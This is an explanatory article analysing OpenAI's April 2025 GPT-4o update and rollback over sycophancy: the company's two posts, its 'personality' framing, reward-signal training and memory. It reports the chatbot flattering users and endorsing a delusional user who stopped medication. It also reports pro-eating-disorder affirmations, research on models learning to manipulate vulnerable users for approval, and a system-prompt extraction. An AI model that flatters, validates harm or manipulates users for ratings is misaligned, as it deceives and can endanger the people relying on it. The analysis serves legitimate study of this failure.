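# How OpenAI explained the April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback as a personality failure

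## The update, the rollback and OpenAI's two explanations

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them so much that many found it absurd and some found it dangerous. AI researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate its user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant.

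OpenAI explained the episode in two posts on its website, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April 2025 and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May 2025. In the first, the company presented the update as an attempt to improve ChatGPT's "default personality", its name for how the chatbot behaves and sounds when the user has changed no settings. In the second, it counted personality among the problems that should be enough to stop a release.

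### How OpenAI trains and tests an update

OpenAI trains a model like GPT-4o in stages. The model first learns language and a good deal of knowledge from an enormous body of text, but it has no consistent way of answering people until the next stage, post-training. According to OpenAI's second post, the company begins post-training by fine-tuning the model on ideal answers written by humans or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

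A reward signal is a score, and OpenAI combines many of them. Some measure whether an answer is correct or safe, others whether it follows the company's rules of conduct or whether users like it. The weight given to each matters a great deal. Suppose two answers to a question differ only in that one opens by complimenting the user. If the combined score is slightly higher for the complimentary answer, and this holds across many thousands of prompts, training will tend to produce a model that opens with compliments, though nobody intended it.

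A developer can also change a model's behavior without retraining it by editing the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation and usually hidden from the user. OpenAI can rewrite this prompt in an evening, but post-training has already shaped how the model behaves. Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behavior, considered system prompts too blunt a tool for something as delicate as disagreeing gracefully, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

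Between GPT-4o's arrival in ChatGPT in May 2024 and the end of April 2025, OpenAI released five major updates focused on personality and helpfulness. Each combined many small changes, which staff had often tested separately, into a single candidate. Before any user saw the candidate, offline evaluations tested it on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, personality and other areas. Safety evaluations, which could stop a release, dealt mostly with the harm a malicious user might do. Experienced staff also talked with the candidate to judge how it felt to use, which people at OpenAI call a vibe check. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared them with everyone else on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and how much they used the product.

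### The Model Spec on flattery

OpenAI had already stated in its Model Spec that its models should not flatter. The Model Spec is a public document that "defines how we want our AI models to behave", according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). The company first published it in May 2024 and revised it in February and April 2025. The February revision, about ten weeks before the update, addressed over-agreeable models, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, cites the sycophancy episode as an example of the gap between what developers promise and what their models do.

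OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) of 11 April, the version in force at the time, contains a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". Under it, the substance of an answer to a factual question should not change with the user's phrasing or stated opinion. The model may acknowledge or empathize with the reasons for that opinion, but it should not adopt the opinion just to agree. When people ask for criticism of their ideas or work, it should behave like "a firm sounding board" and not like "a sponge that doles out praise". In one example, a user asks for feedback on a haiku that lacks the traditional syllable count. The approved answer has many kind words for the poem but mentions the syllable count, while an answer with similar kind words that leaves it out is marked as a violation. A neighboring section rules out even white lies meant to make someone feel better.

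The rule against sycophancy was a default. A user or developer could switch it off with an explicit instruction, but the drift of a conversation alone could not. OpenAI also conceded in the same document that its released models did not yet fully reflect the Spec, so the April update violated a stated aim rather than a guarantee. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, still told Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, that it was concerning to see the company train and deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

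### From rollout to rollback

Some users were complaining before the April update reached anyone. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025) reproduced an 18 April post whose writer called ChatGPT "the biggest suckup I've ever met". GPT-4o had last been updated on 27 March.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The 25 April entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds", which the company hoped would make the model more proactive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X the same day that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality" (post reproduced in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman pulls the plug on ChatGPT-4o's sycophantic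 update*, 2025).

OpenAI's second post opens with April 25 as the release date and says further down that a gradual rollout started on the 24th. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, gives only the 25th, which is consistent with OpenAI's account. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* does the same.

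On 25 April, Altman replied to a post on X that described the model as "very yes-man like lately", according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). He agreed that "it glazes too much", slang for heaping on praise, and promised a fix. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's latest build is such a pathological ass-kisser* (2025) gives the same date for his reply. The rollout had barely finished, so "lately" probably referred at least partly to the previous version.

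Over the weekend, users posted many screenshots on X and Reddit while OpenAI watched early usage and feedback. On Sunday 27 April, Altman went further and wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*, he added that the personality had some very good parts, and that some fixes would come that day and others within the week. When a user asked whether the old personality could return, he replied that OpenAI would eventually need to offer "multiple options". Hill and Valentino-DeVries place the "last couple of" remark after the failure of the update, but Altman wrote it after the complaints and before the rollback began.

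OpenAI first responded late on Sunday night with a new system prompt that instructed the model to avoid flattery. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, announced the patch on X and wrote that the company had originally launched with a system message that had unintended effects. In *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, Willison (2025) first concluded that the old prompt had caused the whole problem. He corrected this after OpenAI confirmed that the suspect phrase was not the cause and that the patch was a temporary workaround during the rollback. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that such a patch could have only a limited effect, because once fine-tuning has made a model sycophantic, the behavior sits in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the developer cannot simply toggle it off. The Decoder reported his comment in *OpenAI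 rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

On Monday 28 April the teams responsible for ChatGPT gathered in an improvised war room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, and the company started to replace the update with an earlier version from late March. This took around 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. On Tuesday the 29th Altman reported that all free users were back on the earlier version and that he hoped paying users would follow later that day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Altman had referred to "updates" in the plural, which included the late March version.

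OpenAI published its first post late on 29 April. Jang took questions on Reddit within hours of the rollback, and the second post followed on 2 May. GPT-4o itself remained available in ChatGPT until February 2026.

### Why a "subtle" update became news

OpenAI wrote in the second post that it had not proactively announced the change because it had expected "a fairly subtle update." Users had little information beyond Altman's post and the brief release note, and most learned that something had changed from the model's answers.

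OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a fault in a small fraction of conversations would have reached a very large number of people. This fault was also unusually easy to spot. Anyone can see that a chatbot has called a joke business plan a work of genius and post a screenshot, whereas a subtle error in a legal or medical answer takes an expert to find. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wrote in a comment reported by VentureBeat that people were talking about sycophancy that week because GPT-4o was so bad at it, and that later systems would flatter in ways that are harder to detect.

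*Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, Gerken's report for the BBC, led its examples with a Reddit user who said ChatGPT had congratulated them for stopping their medication. OpenAI declined to comment on that case, and an anonymous screenshot is weak evidence of how often such answers occurred, but it moved the discussion from taste to safety. Emmett Shear, who had briefly been OpenAI's interim chief executive, warned publicly that tuning models to please people becomes dangerous when honesty gives way to likability. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) wrote that several journalists had contacted him about covering the problem, and that he found it most notable that OpenAI had published its first post on its news site.

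OpenAI later acknowledged that the reaction was also strong because people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The company had seen much less of this even a year earlier and had not treated it as a primary focus. A change in tone can matter a good deal to someone deciding whether to leave a job or a marriage, even if it would hardly matter to someone debugging code.

### The two posts

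The first post is under 600 words long, and Willison called it "relatively thin". OpenAI wrote it mainly to tell users that the update was gone and briefly explain why. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and the model had drifted toward answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". It promised to refine its training and system prompts against sycophancy, strengthen safeguards for honesty, widen its evaluations, and let more users test models before release. It also promised users more control, including real-time feedback and a choice of several default personalities, and said it was exploring ways to gather "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behavior.

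The second post is about four times as long and explains how OpenAI trains, reviews and releases updates, and why its checks had let this one through. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, likened it to a good postmortem of a service outage. OpenAI disclosed that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that no test in its release process had specifically measured sycophancy, and that it had launched the update even though some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. It said launching was "the wrong call". It promised to approve model behavior explicitly before each launch and to treat faults of personality, reliability or honesty as reason enough to stop a release, even when the A/B results look good. For some updates, it planned an opt-in "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try a model early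 and give feedback directly. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more closely whether models follow the Model Spec. Finally, it promised to announce its changes to ChatGPT, even subtle ones, and describe their known limitations.

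## What OpenAI meant by personality

The word "personality", singular or plural, occurs four times in each of OpenAI's posts, though the posts differ in length. In the first post, "default" precedes it every time. OpenAI wrote that it had adjusted the model's default personality to make it "feel more intuitive and effective". The company said it had designed this personality to be useful, supportive and respectful of different values, and that the personality deeply affects how people experience and trust ChatGPT. It also said users would be able to choose from several personalities. These statements describe personality as a product feature that the company adjusts, that customers care about, and that customers will be able to change if they dislike the default.

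OpenAI dropped the word "default" in its second post. It used "personality" there to describe the focus of its earlier GPT-4o updates, to name one of the things its offline evaluations test, and twice to name a kind of fault that should stop a launch. When it explained what went wrong in training and why the review missed it, OpenAI wrote about "behavior" instead of "personality", and about "tone and style" when it described what had worried some of its testers. The adjustment to the model's personality, which was central to the first post's explanation, therefore has almost no part in the second's.

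OpenAI did not define "personality" in either post, and the best clue to its meaning is what people contrasted it with. Altman's announcement of the update paired it with intelligence. The list of evaluations separates it from mathematics and coding, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries write of OpenAI improving the chatbot's personality, memory and intelligence. Used this way, personality is roughly everything about a model's quality except its abilities, including its use of emoji and exclamation marks and how readily it tells people they are wrong.

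OpenAI's description of the fault also changed between the posts. On 29 April the company wrote that the model's answers had been "overly supportive but disingenuous", and that sycophantic conversations could be uncomfortable, unsettling and distressing. On 2 May it wrote that beyond "just being uncomfortable or unsettling", such behavior could raise safety concerns, including around mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior. It said the model had flattered people, validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The word "safe" appears once in the 29 April post, where OpenAI says how far it will let users adjust ChatGPT.

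The later list is more serious because it goes beyond flattering the user to include doubt, anger and impulsive action, which usually concern someone or something else, such as a spouse, an employer or a diagnosis. A reader of the first post would picture a chatbot that gushes, while a reader of the second would picture one that takes the user's side in a quarrel after hearing only the user's account.

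In the first post, OpenAI used the word "disingenuous", an accusation of insincerity, and then promised more guardrails for honesty. OpenAI dropped that charge in the second post, which uses neither "disingenuous" nor "honesty". The nearest term there is "deception", which OpenAI listed as a separate problem. A reader therefore needs both posts, the short first one for OpenAI's admission about honesty and the longer second one for its admission about safety.

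### From the aim of the update to its fault

OpenAI never laid out its reasoning formally, but its first post implies that the problem was one of personality because the update changed ChatGPT's personality and the problem showed in how the model treated people. Altman had already blamed the personality in his weekend post, and OpenAI did the same on X, where it promised "additional fixes to model personality", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025).

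The update was aimed largely at personality, but not only at that. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who specializes in post-training, described it as a new set of model weights meant to improve many tasks, with most of the "improvements" in personality (Lambert (2025), *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, scare quotes his). According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, trying to make it better at science, coding and "fuzzier traits, like intuition". In its second post, OpenAI listed some of the update's ingredients, naming better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, but did not list personality. Personality seems to have been a result OpenAI wanted from the combined changes rather than one of the changes themselves, which included a new reward signal.

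OpenAI meant the update to change GPT-4o's personality, but the resulting failure was not necessarily one of personality. If a drugmaker reformulates a cough syrup to taste better and accidentally changes the dose, it has a dosing problem. Whether "personality" is a fair name for the April failure depends on what was wrong with the answers. It is fair if the fault lay in their tone, but it leaves something out if an answer would have been just as bad in a neutral tone.

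### Four answers, with the tone removed

The mildest of the well-known examples comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Those two words have hardly any tone to remove. If they are at fault, it is because they rate a poor idea too highly, and drier wording would not change that. The example is weak evidence, since the user was joking and two quoted words do not show whether the rest of the reply joked back.

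ChatGPT's answer about selling excrement on a stick, which Willison quoted at length, was effusive in tone and used the word "genius" more than once. It also made a claim about the plan itself, telling the user that they had clearly thought through production, safety, marketing and positioning. Someone who believed that might skip work that still needed doing.

The stakes were much higher when users discussed medication. VentureBeat's *Ex OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) reproduces a test by the owner of an X account that is often critical of AI. Posing as a patient, they told GPT-4o that they had stopped taking their medications and left their family, whom they blamed for radio signals coming through the walls. GPT-4o thanked them for their trust, wrote "good for you", praised them for taking control of their life and wrote that it was proud of them for "speaking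 your truth so clearly and powerfully". SiliconANGLE reported a similar answer to a Reddit user who announced a plan to stop taking medication: "I am so proud of you, and I honor your journey."

A curt version of the answer to the supposed patient would be no safer, because it would still approve of stopping treatment and leaving the family, and still present a delusion as something the person knows "deep down". ChatGPT could have kept the thanks and the kindness while saying that it was worried and urging the person to call their doctor, and few people would have called that answer sycophantic.

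The separation is not complete. The reply ended by telling the patient that they were not alone and that ChatGPT was there with them. In most conversations this would be ordinary comfort, but for someone who has just left their family because of a delusion, it offers a chatbot in the family's place and so becomes a kind of advice.

The screenshot is evidence that GPT-4o could answer in this way, but it offers little evidence of how often it did. When an editor at The Verge entered the same text, GPT-4o gave a more measured reply, according to a report carried by techyes. That does not discredit the original, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. VentureBeat also dates the account's post to Monday 28 April, after OpenAI had begun patching the system prompt, so the model may have been under different instructions when it gave the two answers.

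The last of the four answers hardly involves flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites Bloomberg for the case of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder, described embracing hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations to celebrate that state. ChatGPT's replies included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

Here the user's request for affirmations called for a fervent tone, and ChatGPT's mistake was to write them at all. OpenAI's Model Spec divides risks into misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions, and it describes the last as cases where a model causes harm simply by doing as it is told. Its examples include instructions for self-harm. The affirmations easily fit that category, and a model with a dry, impersonal manner could have written them too.

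In each case, then, the main fault would remain even if the tone changed. The Model Spec's haiku example relies on the same distinction between kind words and a missing criticism. The users in these four examples were joking or pretending. Their screenshots show what the model would write, and nobody in them was harmed.

### A matter of taste

These answers strengthen the main objection to OpenAI's wording, that "personality" makes a failure of honesty and safety sound like a matter of taste. People usually judge a personality by whether they like it, rather than whether it is accurate or could put someone in hospital.

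One line in particular from OpenAI encouraged readers to see the failure as a matter of taste. After conceding that good qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects, OpenAI continued: "And with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week", across every culture, "a single default can't capture every preference." The remark about preferences is true, but the "And" links it to an admission of fault, which makes OpenAI's mistake look like something people merely disagree about. When a user asked for affirmations of hunger, ChatGPT failed by satisfying the preference that user had stated.

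In her answers on Reddit, Joanne Jang discussed two different problems as matters of personality. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT could have multiple preset personalities for you to interact with*, she said her team was working toward a default personality that "might be palatable for all users", and added that this was not feasible but that they had to get somewhere. She also acknowledged an internal debate about how much personality is too much. This was a matter of taste, since some people had enjoyed the outgoing, emoji-rich version, especially for brainstorming and design, and others had found it cringeworthy. VentureBeat reported that she also said in the same session that future models would need to distinguish affirming support from uncritical agreement, a problem that offering more styles would not solve.

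OpenAI already had a more precise way to separate the two in its Model Spec, which ranks rules by who can override them. Context can override guidelines, so a user who asks for realistic pirate talk can expect some swearing. The rule against sycophancy is a user-level default, which is firmer. Users cannot override platform rules, which cover direct physical harm among other things. Under this ranking, too many exclamation marks would fall somewhere near the guidelines and an overpraised haiku at the user level, while the medication and hunger answers come close to what the platform rules exist to prevent. OpenAI could have told its users which of these had failed, but it used the term "default personality", which covers all of them.

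Some people who rejected the word also questioned OpenAI's motives. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user wrote that the personality explanation "sidesteps the core concern" and called the flattery manipulation. The user thought OpenAI had probably trained the model to flatter people so that they would talk longer, come to depend on it and eventually pay, but offered no evidence beyond the flattery.

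The software engineer Sean Goedecke made a more careful case for a rival label, "dark pattern". A dark pattern is an interface that tricks people into doing something they would rather not do, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel. In *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, Goedecke argued that constant praise that keeps people talking is also a dark pattern. When readers objected that the labs had not intended it, he replied that he thought they largely had, but that intent didn't matter. A broken unsubscribe button leaves the customer stuck whether or not the company broke it on purpose.

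Lambert, by contrast, thought too many people were attributing a simple error of training and evaluation to malice. He reported that the people who shape model behavior at several labs did not have user retention "remotely on their radar". Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the rate at which people came back to ChatGPT had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025, which gives some reason to doubt that the whole company was so unconcerned with retention. The objection to the word "personality" applies even if the failure of honesty was accidental.

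Some users also treated ChatGPT's personality as a matter of taste. Another user in the forum thread defended the validation, writing that many people now used ChatGPT as a therapist, that it offered kindness they found nowhere else, and that it would challenge them if they asked. Someone else disliked the way ChatGPT kept grading people, as good enough or as better than most, when they had only mentioned something they had done. This user thought the habit could be harmful but suggested offering different models in case other people enjoyed it.

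### Personality as a word for behavior

OpenAI can reasonably reply to the objection by saying that it uses "personality" for behavior in general and doesn't mean anything trivial by it. In its first post, it used "personality" and "behavior" interchangeably and offered a choice of personalities as one way to give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. In the second, it listed personality alongside hallucination, deception and reliability as grounds for blocking a launch. Jang's team was called Model Behavior, even though Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe it as responsible for ChatGPT's tone.

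People outside the company used "personality" in much the same way, including some who were alarmed. Fortune reported that ChatGPT's "new personality" conflicted with the Model Spec, which implies that a personality can break a rule. Emmett Shear, who called the people-pleasing dangerous, described it as "the inevitable result of shaping LLM personalities using A/B tests and controls", in a post quoted by VentureBeat. Simon Willison called OpenAI's first post thin and was "delighted" with the second, but he used the word throughout and called the incident "an AI personality bug". A bug is a departure from what software is supposed to do, so his phrase adopts OpenAI's term and rules out the idea that users simply had different preferences.

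The reply holds up less well against the exact wording of OpenAI's second post, which refers to "personality and other behavioral issues". This makes personality one kind of behavior among several, and the same list includes deception as another. If sycophancy counts as a personality fault, then OpenAI classifies telling someone that a hopeless plan is brilliant separately from deceiving them, although its Model Spec puts the rule against sycophancy close to the rule against lying. By 2 May the company plainly regarded personality as serious enough to stop a release, but it is much less clear that it regarded the April answers as dishonest.

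Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School and writes about using AI, accepted the term "personality" but drew a different lesson from it. In *Personality and Persuasion* he argued that small changes to an AI's personality can alter whole conversations and perhaps what people do afterwards. His best evidence came from LM Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. Meta had entered a private version of its Llama 4 Maverick model. When asked for a riddle whose answer is 3.145, the model gave a long, chatty reply full of emoji and compliments, but the riddle made no sense. The tester still preferred it to a dull but correct riddle from Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

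This is one vote on one riddle, but it shows a problem with dividing tone from substance. Although the two can be separated in the text, as the medication answer shows, a reader may still mistake a friendly answer for a good one. A critic who dismisses personality as a matter of taste would miss this, as would a company that treats it as a setting. Mollick also pointed out that a model can persuade people without charm. In one study he described, three rounds of conversation with the older GPT-4 weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect was still there three months later. A follow-up found that relevant facts and arguments had caused the change. A plain-spoken model with bad advice could presumably be persuasive too.

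Lambert asked whether the April model was a far better assistant in most conversations but did not work for personal reflection and debate. OpenAI has published nothing that would settle the question. If the answer is yes, the same eager manner could have been pleasant during a coding task and dangerous when the user later asked about their medication. Users rating the model on ordinary tasks would then have had good reason to press thumbs-up.

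## The training explanation and whether one update was to blame

In its second post, OpenAI wrote that the April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new signal based on users' ratings, such as thumbs-up presses. It believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also thought the ratings had probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

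On this account, the failure didn't require anyone to make an obviously bad change. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the primary reward signal scores an honest answer 0.30 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.12 toward flattery. The honest answer still leads by 0.18 after one change and by 0.06 after two, but after all three the flattering answer leads by 0.06. A team that tested each change alone would have found that the honest answer scored higher every time.

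Even a lead of 0.06 can matter in reinforcement learning. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a difference makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They considered prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and compared answers that endorse the belief with answers that correct it. Under light training, endorsement becomes more common if endorsing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. For a single prompt, the rate of endorsement changes by roughly

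β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for endorsing − average reward for correcting),

where p is the share of answers that endorsed the belief before training and β measures how hard training pushes toward high scores. If the model almost always corrected the user to begin with, p(1 − p) is close to zero and little changes.

Their exact formula also covers heavier training. If every flattering answer earns one score and every honest answer another, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(β × d), where d is the flattering score minus the honest score. The table below applies this to the invented scores, assuming a β of 10 and a model that flatters in half its answers before reinforcement learning. Both of these figures are also invented.

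| Changes included | Honest answer's lead in score | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 5% |
| One | 0.18 | 14% |
| Two | 0.06 | 35% |
| Three | −0.06 | 65% |

Each change in this example does some damage by itself, but the flattering answer becomes more likely than the honest one only with the third. Someone testing a model with one change would find it honest most of the time and might well like whatever else the change had improved. They would notice the rise in flattering answers from 5% to 14% only if they were counting them, and OpenAI had no release test that counted them.

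The example assumes that the effects simply add up, which OpenAI never said. A signal based on ratings competes directly with the other reward signals, but memory and fresher data are not rewards, and OpenAI did not explain how they could weaken one. One guess is that newer training examples might have changed the model's habits before reinforcement learning began.

OpenAI also left out most of what an outsider would need to check its account. It did not disclose what the primary signal measured, how much weight it gave the ratings, how many ratings it used, or how much more sycophantic the new model was than the old one. It called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". The most informative evidence would come from training several models, each with a different one of the changes left out, but OpenAI published no such comparison.

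Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported a simpler explanation. The April version was called HH inside OpenAI, and the teams that examined how it was made found that they had given too much weight in training to ChatGPT exchanges that users liked. This is closer to OpenAI's first post, which blamed a focus on short-term feedback, than to its second, which blamed a combination of changes. Both explanations could be true if user ratings were the largest of several causes. A company can correct a single signal by reducing its weight, but it has to test changes together if it thinks a combination caused the problem.

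### What a thumbs-up rewards

How new the use of ratings was is not entirely clear. In its first post, OpenAI said it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach its models to apply the Model Spec. Three days later, it wrote that the April update had "introduced" an additional signal based on the same kind of data. Willison was surprised that this seemed to be the first such use, since OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years. Perhaps the company had earlier used them indirectly, for example to pick out good training examples, and only now used them to score answers during reinforcement learning.

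A standard reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person has chosen one over the other, but ChatGPT users rate one answer at a time. Lambert therefore thought OpenAI had probably produced the score by training a model to predict whether a user would press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. He suspected that this predictor was too easy to over-optimize, meaning that GPT-4o could learn to raise the predicted rating without giving better answers.

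OpenAI defended the signal by arguing that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is reasonable, but it barely applies to the thumbs-up. Lambert had long wondered who regularly presses the thumbs-up. He also quoted John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left, who thought sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. ChatGPT users rate answers to their own prompts, and they may care a lot about being right.

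In November 2024, about five months before the update, Williams and Carroll published *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to win approval through manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else. Real users may respond differently from simulated ones, so the experiment shows that the danger exists but not how large it was for GPT-4o.

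Data from real people are more mixed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public collections of people's choices between AI answers. The share of cases in which people preferred the more validating answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less validating one by 10.6 percentage points in a collection from Anthropic's crowdworkers, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called LM Arena, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on people in five countries. In all three, the two answers were most often equally validating. Much of the preference for validation also appeared where the user had been right, so agreeing was correct.

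Thumbs-up ratings may still have contributed to the sycophancy, even though these figures count against the idea that people simply like flattery. Of the three collections, Chatbot Arena is probably the closest to ChatGPT's ratings, because its voters are ordinary users judging answers on an open website. When those users made moral or interpersonal claims that the researchers' AI grader judged invalid, the preference for validation rose to 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, it was slightly negative for the same kind of claim. The preference in Chatbot Arena was also about twice as strong when the stakes were high as when they were low. People who want approval for a personal decision, such as cutting off a sister, are presumably less reliable judges of an answer than people who want a spreadsheet fixed.

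Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a model could learn the wrong lesson from sensible ratings. If most users are right most of the time, rewarding agreement will usually be correct, but training may still teach the model to agree even when the user is wrong. This would fit the possibility Lambert raised, of a model that worked well except in personal reflection and debate.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, supports that picture. It looks for conversations that could distort people's beliefs or lead them to hand their moral judgments or important decisions to the chatbot. Users rated these conversations above the baseline. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for such harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software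 development, which made up about 40% of use. An average rating across all conversations would mostly reflect the harmless ones, and the potentially harmful ones would tend to raise it.

### Memory

OpenAI was most cautious about blaming memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT carry information about a user from one conversation to another. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy "in some cases", but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. Willison, who had been suspicious of the feature, took this as a sign that it might have contributed, but not as proof. Lambert explained that OpenAI might not know because testing memory before a release would mean inventing users with realistic histories, and the company could hardly invent enough of them to represent ChatGPT's actual users.

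Later research makes OpenAI's suspicion more plausible. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, then tested how five models answered requests for personal advice with and without material from those conversations. Adding a memory profile of the user was associated with an increase in overly agreeable answers of 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout and OpenAI's newer GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A conversation with a different person also raised it, so the models were responding to more than accurate knowledge of the user.

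None of these results come from the April version of GPT-4o, and models differ too much to apply one model's numbers to another. But memory could have mattered in a different way from the reward signal, because it affects answers during the conversation, after training is over. Two people using the same model may therefore get different amounts of flattery. Restoring an older model would not by itself erase what ChatGPT had stored about them.

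### Why suspicion fell on the system prompt

For a few days, many people outside OpenAI had a much simpler explanation, which was that the system prompt had caused the sycophancy. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had got ChatGPT to reveal its system prompt before and after the Sunday night patch, and Willison published a comparison. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference, and continued, "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The second instruction sounds like it would make a model sycophantic, and the patch had removed both. Together with McLaughlin's remark about unintended effects, the removal looked like an admission that the prompt was to blame.

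OpenAI then said the phrase was not to blame, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt long before the sycophancy began. If so, the phrase alone cannot explain the change.

Still, an old instruction can start to matter when a new model follows it more closely. In its release notes for 27 March, OpenAI said the model had become better at following instructions and understanding the intent behind people's prompts. OpenAI has not said that this strengthened the effect of the instruction to match the user's vibe, but it could have, and that would reconcile McLaughlin's remark with the company's later denial.

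The experts Goldman consulted focused on training. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, thought that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. Steven Adler warned that telling a model not to be sycophantic might only teach it to avoid sycophancy "when it'll be obvious". His warning applies to reward signals as much as to prompts. If raters penalize only the flattery they notice, training can favor flattery they miss.

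### The promise to weigh long-term satisfaction

OpenAI blamed short-term feedback and promised in its first post to revise how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". The idea is attractive because a person may enjoy hearing that their business plan is brilliant but think differently six months later, after losing their money. Measuring satisfaction then would penalize the flattery. OpenAI did not say how it would measure long-term satisfaction or over what period, and it did not repeat the promise in the second post.

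Joe Edelman, who works on aligning technology with human values, objected that long-term satisfaction may track addiction. Someone who depends on a chatbot can remain satisfied with it for a long time and may be very unlikely to rate it badly. The objection is strongest if OpenAI infers satisfaction from whether people come back. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that people who received HH in the A/B test were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. Simply replacing thumbs-up ratings with return visits would therefore have given OpenAI even more reason to release it.

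OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is surely right for most people, as it is for a search engine or a calendar. But a return visit looks the same in the data whether the person came back for help with a tax form or because they no longer talk to anyone else.

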